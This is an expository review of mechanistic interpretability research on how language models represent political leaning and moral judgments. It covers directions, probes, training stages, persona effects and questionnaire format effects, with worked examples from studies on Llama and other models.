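# Locating political and moral dispositions inside language models

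## What a direction inside a language model is, and how models are trained

A language model is a computer program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Chat assistants run on such models, and *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) reviews several studies that found their answers to political questionnaires left-leaning. It is hard to tell from a questionnaire where such a lean comes from, so some researchers examine the numbers the model computes between question and answer. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. Much of what these researchers report about politics and morality is described in terms of directions, and understanding a direction requires some idea of what the numbers are and how training shapes them.

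### From a sentence to a prediction

Medicare for All is a proposal for universal public health insurance in the United States, popular on the left and unpopular on the right. Tam gave the unfinished sentence "Medicare for All would" to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). One version, which Meta had trained only to predict text, continued with "be a disaster for the American people". The other, which Meta had trained further into an assistant, began a neutral description of a proposed reform. Both versions have the same architecture, the transformer, and run the sentence through the same steps, so they differ only in the values of their parameters.

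The program first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Common words usually get their own token, and rarer ones are split into pieces. For example, "advocates" is split into "advoc" and "ates" in the political essays that a different model wrote for *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025). Suppose for simplicity that our sentence makes four tokens, one per word. The model looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position.

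The stream then passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that at any depth the stream is simply the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have contributed, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. For layer 17, leaving out some rescaling:

stream after layer 17 = stream after layer 16 + outputs of 32 attention heads + output of one feed-forward block

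Attention heads move information between positions. At the position of "would", a head compares that position's vector with the vectors at "Medicare", "for", "All" and "would" itself, and turns the four comparisons into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to mix information from the four positions, then adds the mixture to the stream at "would". A head can't draw on later tokens, so no information about "All" can reach the position of "for". Each head works in its own small space, 128 numbers wide in this model, and the model has 32 × 32 = 1,024 heads.

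The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 4,096. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work that describes these blocks as key-value memories. When a pattern in the input matches a stored key, the block adds a stored value that makes certain outputs more likely. For example, a block in the middle of the model might add something about health policy once the heads have brought "Medicare" and "All" together, but this is a guess about this sentence, and nobody has traced it.

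After layer 32, the model takes the final vector at the last position, "would", and compares it with one vector for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For each comparison, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, which gives their dot product. A last step converts the 128,000 dot products into probabilities that add up to one, with higher dot products giving higher probabilities. The program picks a token, say "be", appends it to the sentence and starts again. The prediction uses only the vector at the last position, so what the model has computed about "Medicare" affects the prediction only if attention carries it there.

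Processing our four tokens produces 4 × 32 = 128 intermediate vectors, or about half a million numbers. Each vector is called an activation, or hidden state. A researcher with the model on their own machine can record, replace and restore every one. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) contrasts this freedom with the study of human judges, whose use of evidence psychologists can infer only from their verdicts.

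### Directions, projections and cosines

There is no reason to expect any one of the 4,096 numbers to stand for partisanship. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices around it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special status, so researchers look for directions, which combine all the coordinates with different weights.

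Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096, and a researcher recorded activations for many Republican and many Democratic speeches. The Republican average is (1.5, 2) and the Democratic average is (−1.5, −2). Subtracting the Democratic average from the Republican one gives (3, 4), an arrow that points from the Democratic average to the Republican one. Dividing the arrow by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1.

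To score a new speech, the researcher takes the dot product of its activation with this direction. The result is the projection, or how far the speech lies along the arrow:

| Activation of the speech | Projection onto (0.6, 0.8) | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | Republican side |
| (−3, 1) | −1.8 + 0.8 = −1.0 | Democratic side |
| (4, −3) | 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 | no component along the direction |

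The third speech has the longest vector but still scores zero, because its vector is at right angles to the partisan direction. Zero is midway between the parties here only because the invented averages mirror each other, which real averages rarely do. Tam's partisan score for Llama uses the same calculation in 4,096 dimensions.

Cosine similarity compares two directions. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite). Our (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.96 with (0.8, 0.6), of 0 with (0.8, −0.6), and of −1 with (−0.6, −0.8). Researchers use it to check whether two methods found the same direction, or whether a direction from one model resembles its counterpart in another. For example, Du and colleagues found that the truthfulness directions in a base model and its post-trained version had a high cosine,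 while the directions for refusing harmful requests had a very low one.

Intuitions about angles drawn on paper fail in high dimensions, though. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016, or 1/√4096. A cosine of 0.3 (an angle of 73 degrees) would look small on paper, but random directions would practically never reach it. A cosine near zero, however, is weak evidence that two concepts are unrelated. Early claims that unrelated concepts are at right angles lost some force when others noticed that random vectors nearly are too, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

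### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Partisanship, or any other property, may not have such a direction. Lee and colleagues trace the hypothesis to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman".

Sentiment is the simplest case. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to derive a sentiment direction from the activations of a small model, GPT-2, on positive and negative adjectives such as "incredible" and "horrible". One method subtracted averages, as shown above. Another used only 30 adjectives of each kind, without the labels. The five directions had cosines of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another and at most 0.02 with a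 random direction. The projection onto the sentiment direction also reflected negation. In phrases like "don't doubt it", the projection at the negated word usually changed sign between the first layer and the tenth.

All of this could be true even if the model never used the direction, so the same team intervened on it. In a larger model, Pythia 1.4B, they took pairs of phrases from film reviews, one positive and one negative, and swapped only the component of their activations along the sentiment direction. Using their best direction, this flipped the model's classification in 53.5% of cases, compared with 17.4% for the plain difference of averages and 0.6% for a random direction. Directions with high cosine similarity can evidently differ a good deal in their effects. When the team removed the direction altogether, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying reviews,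 and removing it only at the commas accounted for nearly half of that loss. Commas carry no sentiment of their own, but the model had stored the tone of the preceding clause there. Reading a political leaning from activations therefore requires deciding which token to look at.

The hypothesis generalises the sentiment result in two versions. In the strong version, models represent all features as directions, and in the weak version, they represent some features this way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) rates the strong version "almost certainly false" for language models. Lee and colleagues list fairly clear counterexamples. Models arrange days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition in a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute, perhaps too hard, because a defender can always reply that a failed feature was not one of the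 "some". The survey recommends asking about one feature at a time, in a specific model, layer and set of texts, instead of asking whether the hypothesis is true. It also separates two claims that the literature often conflates, that a linear classifier can recover a feature and that the model uses the feature to produce its output.

How a researcher defines a feature can greatly affect how accurately a classifier detects it. Researchers trained linear classifiers on a model of the board game Othello to tell black pieces from white and got 62–75% accuracy. When they used "my pieces" and "your pieces" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The model contained the information in both cases, but the first labels described it poorly. "Liberal" and "conservative" are also labels chosen by researchers, so a disappointing result with them may reflect the labels rather than a lack of information in the model.

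The meaning of a high projection can also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated ethical from unethical answers. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and supplied a few reversed answers, the two groups switched places along the direction. A direction for factual accuracy flipped in the same way. Even a version of the accuracy direction that they had trained to withstand the opposite-day trick reversed on questions about machine consciousness during a long conversation on that subject.

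A language model can store more features than it has dimensions, because the directions that represent them need only be nearly perpendicular. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features that a model can store and still recover linearly may grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

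### How training makes an assistant

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they run the model on vast amounts of text and adjust its parameters to make each actual next token more probable. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the Allen Institute for AI's model family of that name was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Training continued on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, and then on long documents in a shorter stage. The result is the base model. Its training text will have included party platforms, sermons and online quarrels, so it could have learned what each side says. It may also have been trained on assistant-style data, since Olmo 3's developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the 100-billion-token stage.

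All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but for Llama 3, Meta counted only errors on the assistant's side of the dialogue.

The next stage, preference optimization, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a human or another model has marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict these preferences. They then have the language model generate answers and adjust it towards those that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. For each pair, it computes how much more probable the better answer has become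 since the start of the stage, subtracts the same quantity for the worse answer, and adjusts the parameters to increase the difference. If annotators prefer a balanced summary of Medicare for All to a tirade, training makes the balanced summary relatively more probable without anyone having to write a rule about politics.

Many recent models also undergo reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a program determines whether the answer is right, for instance by running a unit test or comparing it with a reference solution. A program can't check an opinion about abortion this way, so any political tone a model acquires in post-training presumably comes mostly from the example dialogues and the preference pairs, although the last stage of Olmo 3's training also covers general chat.

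Training recipes differ, which affects comparisons between models. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of SFT followed by DPO and, as Tam notes of Llama 3.1, used no reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 has one line of models for explicit reasoning, "Think", and one for ordinary conversation, "Instruct". According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Think line used about 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts, a tiny amount compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. The Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at that stage) rather than from the base model, so a change between base and Instruct may come from training on reasoning.

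### What researchers need, and what they ask

Reading or altering activations requires the model's weights, or parameters. Companies that offer a model only through an online interface give customers its text and, at best, some probabilities. To study post-training, a researcher also needs the matching base model. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, for instance, Naboulsi (2026) compared base and post-trained checkpoints from the same open model families to avoid inferring the effect of post-training from unrelated models. Even open releases can lack a base model, since the developers of Qwen 3 published the post-trained 32-billion-parameter version without one. The evidence therefore comes largely from open models of modest size, such as the six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters that Laubrock compared with their post-trained versions. The developers of Olmo and the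 Swiss model Apertus also released checkpoints from individual training stages, so researchers can identify the stage at which a change occurred.

Researchers mostly use three techniques. In probing, they record a model's activations on many labelled texts and train a simple classifier or regression to predict the labels from the activations. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes. In patching, they copy an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and measure how much the answer changes.

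Researchers use these tools to study two questions about politics and morality. The first is whether they have located the model's own leaning or its knowledge of how liberals and conservatives talk. The second is what post-training did to it. The assistant's even-handed paragraph on Medicare for All could come from a new representation, from an altered version of one that the base model already had, or from the same representation with a different route to the output.

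## Choosing what to measure, and whose view it is

A probe can learn only the distinctions in its labels. If the labels record each speaker's party, the resulting direction separates Republican speakers from Democratic ones, and calling that direction the model's own politics requires further argument. Researchers choose the labels before they record any activations, and later steps rarely correct a poor choice.

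### Political labels

The finest-grained labels come from votes. DW-NOMINATE, a method based on work by the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, places every member of the US Congress on a scale using only records of who votes with whom. Suppose senators A and B voted alike on 95 of 100 bills, while C voted with A on 20 and with B on 23. The method places A and B close together and C far away, and nobody has to decide which bills were liberal. The main scale runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). A second scale captures divisions that the first doesn't, such as regional or racial ones, but the probing studies don't use it.

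DW-NOMINATE scores rate politicians rather than texts. They cover only matters that came to a vote, and party discipline can hide what a member thinks. In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) asked three models for statements by named politicians and recorded the activations just before each statement began. Probes on the best attention head in each model ranked members of the 2019–2021 Congress by their scores with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.88 (1 would be the exact order), in line with what Kim and colleagues had found. When Nourji instead asked the models to spell the politicians' names backwards, a task with no political content, the best heads still reached 0.68 to 0.77, so much of what such probes detect is evidently information the model has stored about the named politician.

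Party labels are cruder, but they can be assigned to text. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, labelled each of 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress with its author's party. A moderate and a hardliner get the same label, and so does a tweet with no political content, such as Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus". When Tam asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct directly for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time, while a probe on its activations reached an AUC of 0.945. Tam attributes part of the gap to tweets without partisan content, which lower accuracy more than AUC. A rough calculation suggests that these tweets explain only part of it. If a third of the tweets gave no clue, and a classifier guessed on those and got all the others right, its AUC would be about 0.94 and its accuracy 83%, well above the model's 64.4%. Either the model failed to use information it had,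 or the probe learned from its many labelled examples a pattern that the model doesn't connect with party.

Ratings of news outlets label text even more coarsely. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) needed liberal and conservative text for a comparison in *Persona Perspectives*, so they labeled whole outlets, with NPR and Politico as liberal and Fox News and National Review as conservative. They call these labels proxies, since a Politico report on a procedural vote counts as liberal text.

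Questionnaires score answers rather than authors. The best known, the Political Compass, has 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It turns the answers into an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), both from −10 to +10. The scoring formula is secret, so *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. In the reconstruction, 18 statements count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither. The statements have hardly changed since 2001, so newer disputes are missing.

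A score near the centre is also ambiguous, because it can reflect either a moderate position or no detectable position. The smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested, a Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, scored near the centre, but its answers pointed left or right about equally often, as random answers would, so it had no detectable position.

### Moral labels

Many moral labels come from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed. Its standard form sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In 2009 Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported that American liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly. This link to politics makes the theory attractive to anyone looking for both moral and political directions in one model.

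Respondents to the theory's questionnaire rate how relevant various considerations are to judging right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered or showed disrespect for authority, and how far they agree with general moral statements. A language model has very probably read the questionnaire and papers about it, so it can produce a typical liberal's or conservative's answers from memory. Vignettes are more concrete. Each describes a short scene in which someone violates one foundation, such as a boy mocking a classmate's stutter (care) or a citizen burning the national flag (loyalty). Because each scene isolates one foundation, vignettes don't show what happens when two conflict, as when loyalty to a friend requires a lie. A probe that sorts vignettes by foundation also shows only that the model can tell kinds of wrong apart, and whether it condemns disloyalty as strongly as cruelty has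 to be measured separately.

Minimal pairs use a simple contrast instead of a theory. Kozlowski and colleagues used 4,000 pairs of first-person actions, one acceptable and one not. In one pair, a worker either truthfully reports being sick or lies about it to avoid a shift. Both actions share a topic, so a probe can't succeed by learning that some topics are bad, though it could still do so by spotting words like "lied". To guard against this, the team also built a second kind of probe from the model's vectors for words such as "ethical" and "wicked". The method is also limited to questions with an answer that nearly everyone accepts, which excludes those on which liberals and conservatives disagree.

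### Three sides in one prompt

None of these labels settles whose side a probe has picked up. Take the invented sentence "Medicare for All would guarantee care for every family", which a Democrat might well post, and put it to a model in three ways:

| What the researcher adds to the sentence | Whose side determines the answer | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Which party does the author belong to?" | The author's | Democratic |
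| "Respond as an American conservative Republican. Do you agree?" | The character's | No |
| "Do you agree?" | The model's own | Yes, no, or a list of arguments |

A model of any political leaning can answer the question about the author, because it only needs to know what the parties say. To play the Republican, it needs the same knowledge and must also follow the instruction. Only the bare question "Do you agree?" depends on the model's disposition, its own tendency to take one side.

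The activations may contain all three at once. The author sounds like a Democrat in every row, so a probe trained on authors' parties could output "Democrat" every time, even while the model is writing a Republican's reply. To separate the three, a researcher needs cases where they differ, such as a conservative character reading Democratic sentences and a liberal one reading Republican sentences. If the probe's output changes with the character while the sentence stays the same, the probe is tracking more than the author.

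### When the model plays a partisan

Kozlowski and colleagues ran a version of this test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave the model a one-line instruction to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, and compared both with an empty instruction and with "Respond as a helpful AI assistant." In each condition, they recorded activations for 9,493 common words and built 33 directions from pairs of opposites, such as good–bad and soft–hard.

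With no instruction, a word's position on the liberal–conservative direction was unrelated to its position on the good–bad direction (a correlation of 0.02). Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" under the liberal persona (0.75), as were words closer to "conservative" under the conservative persona (0.79). Less obvious associations also changed. "Hard" leaned towards "good" under the conservative persona (a cosine of 0.29) and was neutral under the liberal one.

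Seven other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed much the same shifts. The shifts also correlated, at 0.64 on average, with the differences between word vectors that the team trained from scratch on liberal and on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. A one-sentence instruction is thus enough to call up quite detailed knowledge of how each side connects its ideas.

The team then trained probes for truth and for moral acceptability on uncontroversial statements, without any persona, and kept the probes fixed while changing the persona. Accuracy mostly stayed high on new uncontroversial statements, but on contested ones the readings shifted to match the persona. For 150 actions that the language model GPT-5-mini predicted conservatives would endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% under the liberal persona, depending on the type of probe, and 67–97% under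 the conservative persona. A "morality probe" of this kind therefore measures something close to what the current persona would approve of on contested questions.

Without a persona, the probes put most liberal positions on the true or acceptable side. For factual claims, this may reflect accuracy rather than politics, since the topics included climate change and election fraud, where the liberal claim is often correct. The moral readings are harder to explain that way, but even they might describe the assistant character that post-training taught the model to play. It is doubtful that one can find a "real" opinion behind that character. In practice, a disposition is the side the model takes by default, when the prompt doesn't assign it one.

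### Labels from the model's own choices

Measuring a model's default requires labels that come from the model's own choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of possible outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would be scored as indifferent. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property.

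From the choices, they estimated a utility for each outcome: an average μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1, y an average of 0 and both a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. A good fit means that the choices follow a consistent ranking. The fit improved with model size, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular (x over y, y over z, z over x). Probes trained to predict the utilities from activations also improved with size, and came close to the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the choices.

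For politics, the team elicited preferences over 150 US policy proposals and placed the models on a map with more than 30 politicians and party averages. The models clustered together, which the team considers consistent with earlier reports of a left lean. The map is evidence about disposition, but it has two weaknesses. First, the politicians' positions came from Llama 3.3 70B imitating them, so the other models' preferences were compared with one model's knowledge of the politicians. Second, the probes covered the 500 general outcomes, while the political map rests on choices alone, so the study did not locate a political direction inside any model.

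Such labels don't remove the problem of characters either. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) applies the method to choices between tasks, in a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 122 billion, and reports a sign flip when the model plays an evil persona. As a control, it also uses a separate text encoder that processes the tasks but makes no choices. If the encoder's vectors predicted the utilities just as well, the probe might be detecting only what the tasks are about.

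### Whether one axis is enough

"Left" and "right" each combine several positions that don't always occur together. France's National Front, for example, had a far-right reputation but left-leaning economic policies. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, therefore split the left-right axis into four: equality against markets, globalism against nationalism, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. They had GPT-4o write left and right statements about 970 news headlines and derived a direction for each axis in eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

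Averaged over the four axes, at the best layer for each, probes classified new statements with 92–96% accuracy, and simple differences of averages did so with 64–92%. A single left–right probe also did well on these statements, but it lost more accuracy than the four separate probes did on items from two outside questionnaires.

Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85, at layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, between the direction for economic equality (left) and the direction for authority (right). By layer 28 it had fallen to −0.17. They interpret the early correlation as a confusion of left and right that the later layers resolve. But the 0.85 comes from the least accurate of their three methods, and from an early layer where left and right statements still overlap heavily, so it may reflect a poor estimate more than confusion in the model.

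Behaviour gives a better reason to measure more than one axis. Debevc and colleagues asked models to answer the Political Compass as an authoritarian left-winger. Averaged over seven models, excluding Gemma, whose answers were close to random, 74% of the economic answers pointed left, as requested, but only 48% of the social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction, about what chance would give. Refusals don't explain the failure, since the models hardly ever refused when they could answer in free text. A single left-right axis would count this persona as a success and miss the failure on the social answers.

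An axis that works for one country may also fit another badly. Nourji repeated the name-based probing with 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004, using left–right scores computed from their votes much as DW-NOMINATE scores are. The best heads reached 0.42 in Llama 2, 0.67 in Llama 3.1 and 0.46 in Qwen 2.5, far below the American results. US Congresses from the same years gave 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data doesn't explain the gap. The models may have seen less English text about these politicians, or the European axis may differ from the American one, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

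The heads that did best for Congress also tended to do best for the Parliament. Across all heads in a model, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 between either set and the name-reversal task. Nourji concludes that the models represent the two systems in partly the same way. That conclusion covers only left and right, because Nourji did not probe the Parliament's second dimension, support for or opposition to European integration, where an American axis would help least.

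### Do forced-choice tests create the left lean?

Most reports that language models lean left rely on tests that make the model pick an option. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam argues that this format may produce the result. A model asked to agree or disagree that government should regulate corporations more can't reply that there are arguments on both sides, and its forced answers may happen to be ones the test's designers classed as left. Tam instead had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complete 84 unfinished sentences, most of them on contested subjects, and judged all the completions neutral. However, Tam compared these with other researchers' test results and did not test the same model in both formats.

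Kozlowski and colleagues asked the same Llama model about contested claims and actions, once with a free response and once with only "yes" or "no" allowed. They conclude that, without a persona, the model tends to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. This counts against a pure format effect, but not decisively, because "Is it true that...?" invites a verdict even when the answer can be any length, unlike an unfinished sentence about a policy.

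Debevc and colleagues tested a format in between, in which the model first wrote a free answer and then picked the matching option. If the lean came from denying the model room to qualify its answers, it should have shrunk. Instead, scores moved about 0.7 points further towards the libertarian left on both axes, though this difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They moved further still when Qwen models reasoned at length first. Only 12 prompt set-ups per model matched exactly, so this is weak evidence against Tam's explanation.

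Telling models to answer as centrists gives a stronger result. The largest Gemma 3 model then chose milder options, mostly on the same side. Its share of "strongly" answers on economic items fell from 61% to 21%, while the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%. Its unprompted lean was already moderate, since nearly three in ten economic answers pointed right.

Format strongly affects how large the lean appears. On the Political Compass, a respondent who always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 4.4 points towards authoritarian regardless of the statements' content. Debevc and colleagues therefore averaged over reversed option orders and 300 combinations of wording, language and other details. Even so, adding an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" moved the social scores of all 12 model variants 0.6 to 3.1 points towards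 authoritarian in free-text mode.

Changing the language typically moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points in that study, and sometimes by much more in another. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the test to five models in English, Spanish and French. GPT-3.5, the oldest, had an economic score of −5.7 in English and −0.9 in French, while Qwen 2.5's score barely changed. All 15 placements were economically left and 14 were libertarian, but four or five of the ten pairwise rankings between models reversed when the language changed from English. Some of these reversals were between models with nearly equal scores.

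Translation errors can't explain most of these shifts between languages, since 12 of the 13 robust ones remained after a fresh machine translation of the questionnaire. Rewording had more effect. GPT-3.5's shift of 2.1 points between English and Spanish disappeared when the team paraphrased the statements in both languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a study by Weeber and others that used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in five European languages and found very few differences, so the choice of questionnaire matters too.

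These models therefore probably do lean left by default, but the size of the lean and the models' ranking on a test depend heavily on how the questions are asked. Researchers studying activations should collect labels for a disposition across many wordings, option orders and languages, including some free-text answers, because a probe trained on answers to a single template may learn response patterns specific to that template along with the lean.

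## Reading political leaning from activations with probes

To train and test a probe, a researcher runs the model on labeled texts, saves the activations from one place in the model, fits a simple formula that predicts the labels from those activations, and tests the formula on texts left out of the fitting. The choices at each step affect what the test score means.

### From a prompt to a score

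Kim and colleagues tried to predict the DW-NOMINATE scores of members of Congress from a model's activations. They wrote one prompt for each member that asked for a statement by that politician and began the model's answer with words like "In 2019, Elizabeth Warren said that". They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model would produce the statement.

Researchers often probe the activations at the last token because attention only runs backwards, so only that position can have received information from the whole text. The probe's accuracy can therefore depend on how the prompt ends. Hu and colleagues tried adding several phrases to political statements, and accuracy rose most when the prompt ended with "The leaning is". That ending leads the model to classify the statement, so the probe may pick up an answer that the model wouldn't have worked out while, say,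 summarising the same statement.

The researcher also has to choose which vector to save. Kim and colleagues trained a separate probe on the output of every attention head, for a total of 1,024 probes per model with 128 weights each. Tam used the whole residual stream after each layer, so each probe had 4,096 weights.

For labels on a numerical scale, the usual method is ridge regression. It predicts the label yᵢ of text i as the dot product of the activation xᵢ with a list of weights θ, and chooses the weights that minimise

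loss(θ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights. Kim and colleagues fitted 128 weights to 276 lawmakers at a time, so without the second term the weights would partly fit noise in the sample. The strength of the penalty, λ, mattered little. In Llama 2, the best head's rank correlation with the true scores was 0.818 without a penalty, 0.854 at λ = 1 and 0.843 at λ = 1,000.

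For labels with two values, such as Democrat (0) and Republican (1), the usual method is logistic regression. It turns the dot product into a probability p and penalises confident mistakes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

loss(w, b) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

A Republican's tweet adds 0.11 to the loss if the probe assigns a probability of 0.9 that its author is Republican, and 2.3 if the probe assigns 0.1. With either method, the weights form a direction in activation space, and the probe's output depends only on the activation's projection onto it.

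A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training texts by chance, so it should be judged only on texts it wasn't trained on. Kim and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation. They split the lawmakers at random into two halves, fitted each probe on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Tam used five-fold cross-validation.

### Lawmakers and news outlets

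The lawmakers were the 552 people with a score for the 2019–2021 Congress, counting replacements, delegates and the president. Kim and colleagues tested three chat models with seven billion parameters each. All figures in the table are rank correlations on held-out data.

| | Llama 2 Chat | Mistral Instruct | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Average prediction of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
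| Best head with a non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Scores shuffled among lawmakers | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| Scores distorted to sin(10y) | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.558 |
| Scores cubed | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.860 |
| 400 news outlets, same 32 heads, no retraining | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

The best heads are not unusual, since many heads between layers 10 and 20 reached about 0.8, and averaging the 512 best heads in Llama 2, half of the total, still gave 0.848. Once the model has identified a politician, their political leaning seems to be available almost everywhere in the model, so a high score for one head is weak evidence of where the model computes it.

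Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna are both fine-tuned from the same base model, and four of their ten best heads are the same. If each model's best heads were scattered at random, we would expect almost no overlap. This suggests that the base model had some of this arrangement before either developer fine-tuned it.

The non-linear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, did about as well as the linear ones, which supports the claim that the information is available along a direction. The results with shuffled scores are about what chance predicts. Their correlation should be zero on average, but the table shows the best of 1,024 heads, which should reach roughly 0.14 by chance in a sample of this size.

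The remaining checks are harder to interpret because American parties are so polarised. A probe that separated two equally large parties perfectly but ordered the members within each party at random would already have a rank correlation of 0.75. Reaching 0.854 takes a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party, so most of the headline figure could come from separating Republicans from Democrats. A separate correlation for each party would show how well the probes distinguish moderates from hardliners.

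The sine distortion was meant to produce labels that a linear probe can't fit, since sin(10y) rises and falls about three times over the scale. The probes still reached 0.55. Party membership could explain this too. Democrats' scores typically lie around −0.4 and Republicans' around 0.5, where the distorted labels are about 0.76 and −0.96, so a probe that picked up only party would still predict the labels fairly well. Cubing keeps the lawmakers in the same order, so the rank correlation hardly changed, but the share of variance explained fell from about 0.8 to 0.6. Kim and colleagues take the drop as support for the original scale, but cubing also spreads out the extremes and squeezes the moderates together, so party membership explains less of the variance.

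The test on news outlets is more convincing. Kim and colleagues asked the models for statements by 400 outlets, such as Fox News and CNN, and applied the lawmaker probes unchanged. The predictions had correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that has at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst rate each article, so the probes hadn't just learned something peculiar to politicians. The probes did worse on political parties outside the United States. The correlation for the Llama 2 probes was 0.53 across 411 parties, with values of about 0.9 in New Zealand and Australia and negative values in some other countries.

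### Congressional tweets

Tam trained probes on text that partisans wrote, rather than on prompts that name partisans. The training data were last-token activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, with a separate logistic probe for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tam measured the probes' performance by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random Republican tweet a higher score than a random Democratic one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

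AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first few layers and between 0.67 and 0.89 in layers 5 to 13. It passed 0.92 at layer 14 and then rose slowly to 0.945 by the end of the network. At layer 18 it was 0.935 in cross-validation. Tam also gives 0.945 for that layer, apparently from projecting all the tweets onto the finished direction without holding any out, so 0.935 is the better estimate. Tam later used this direction to compare the model with its base version.

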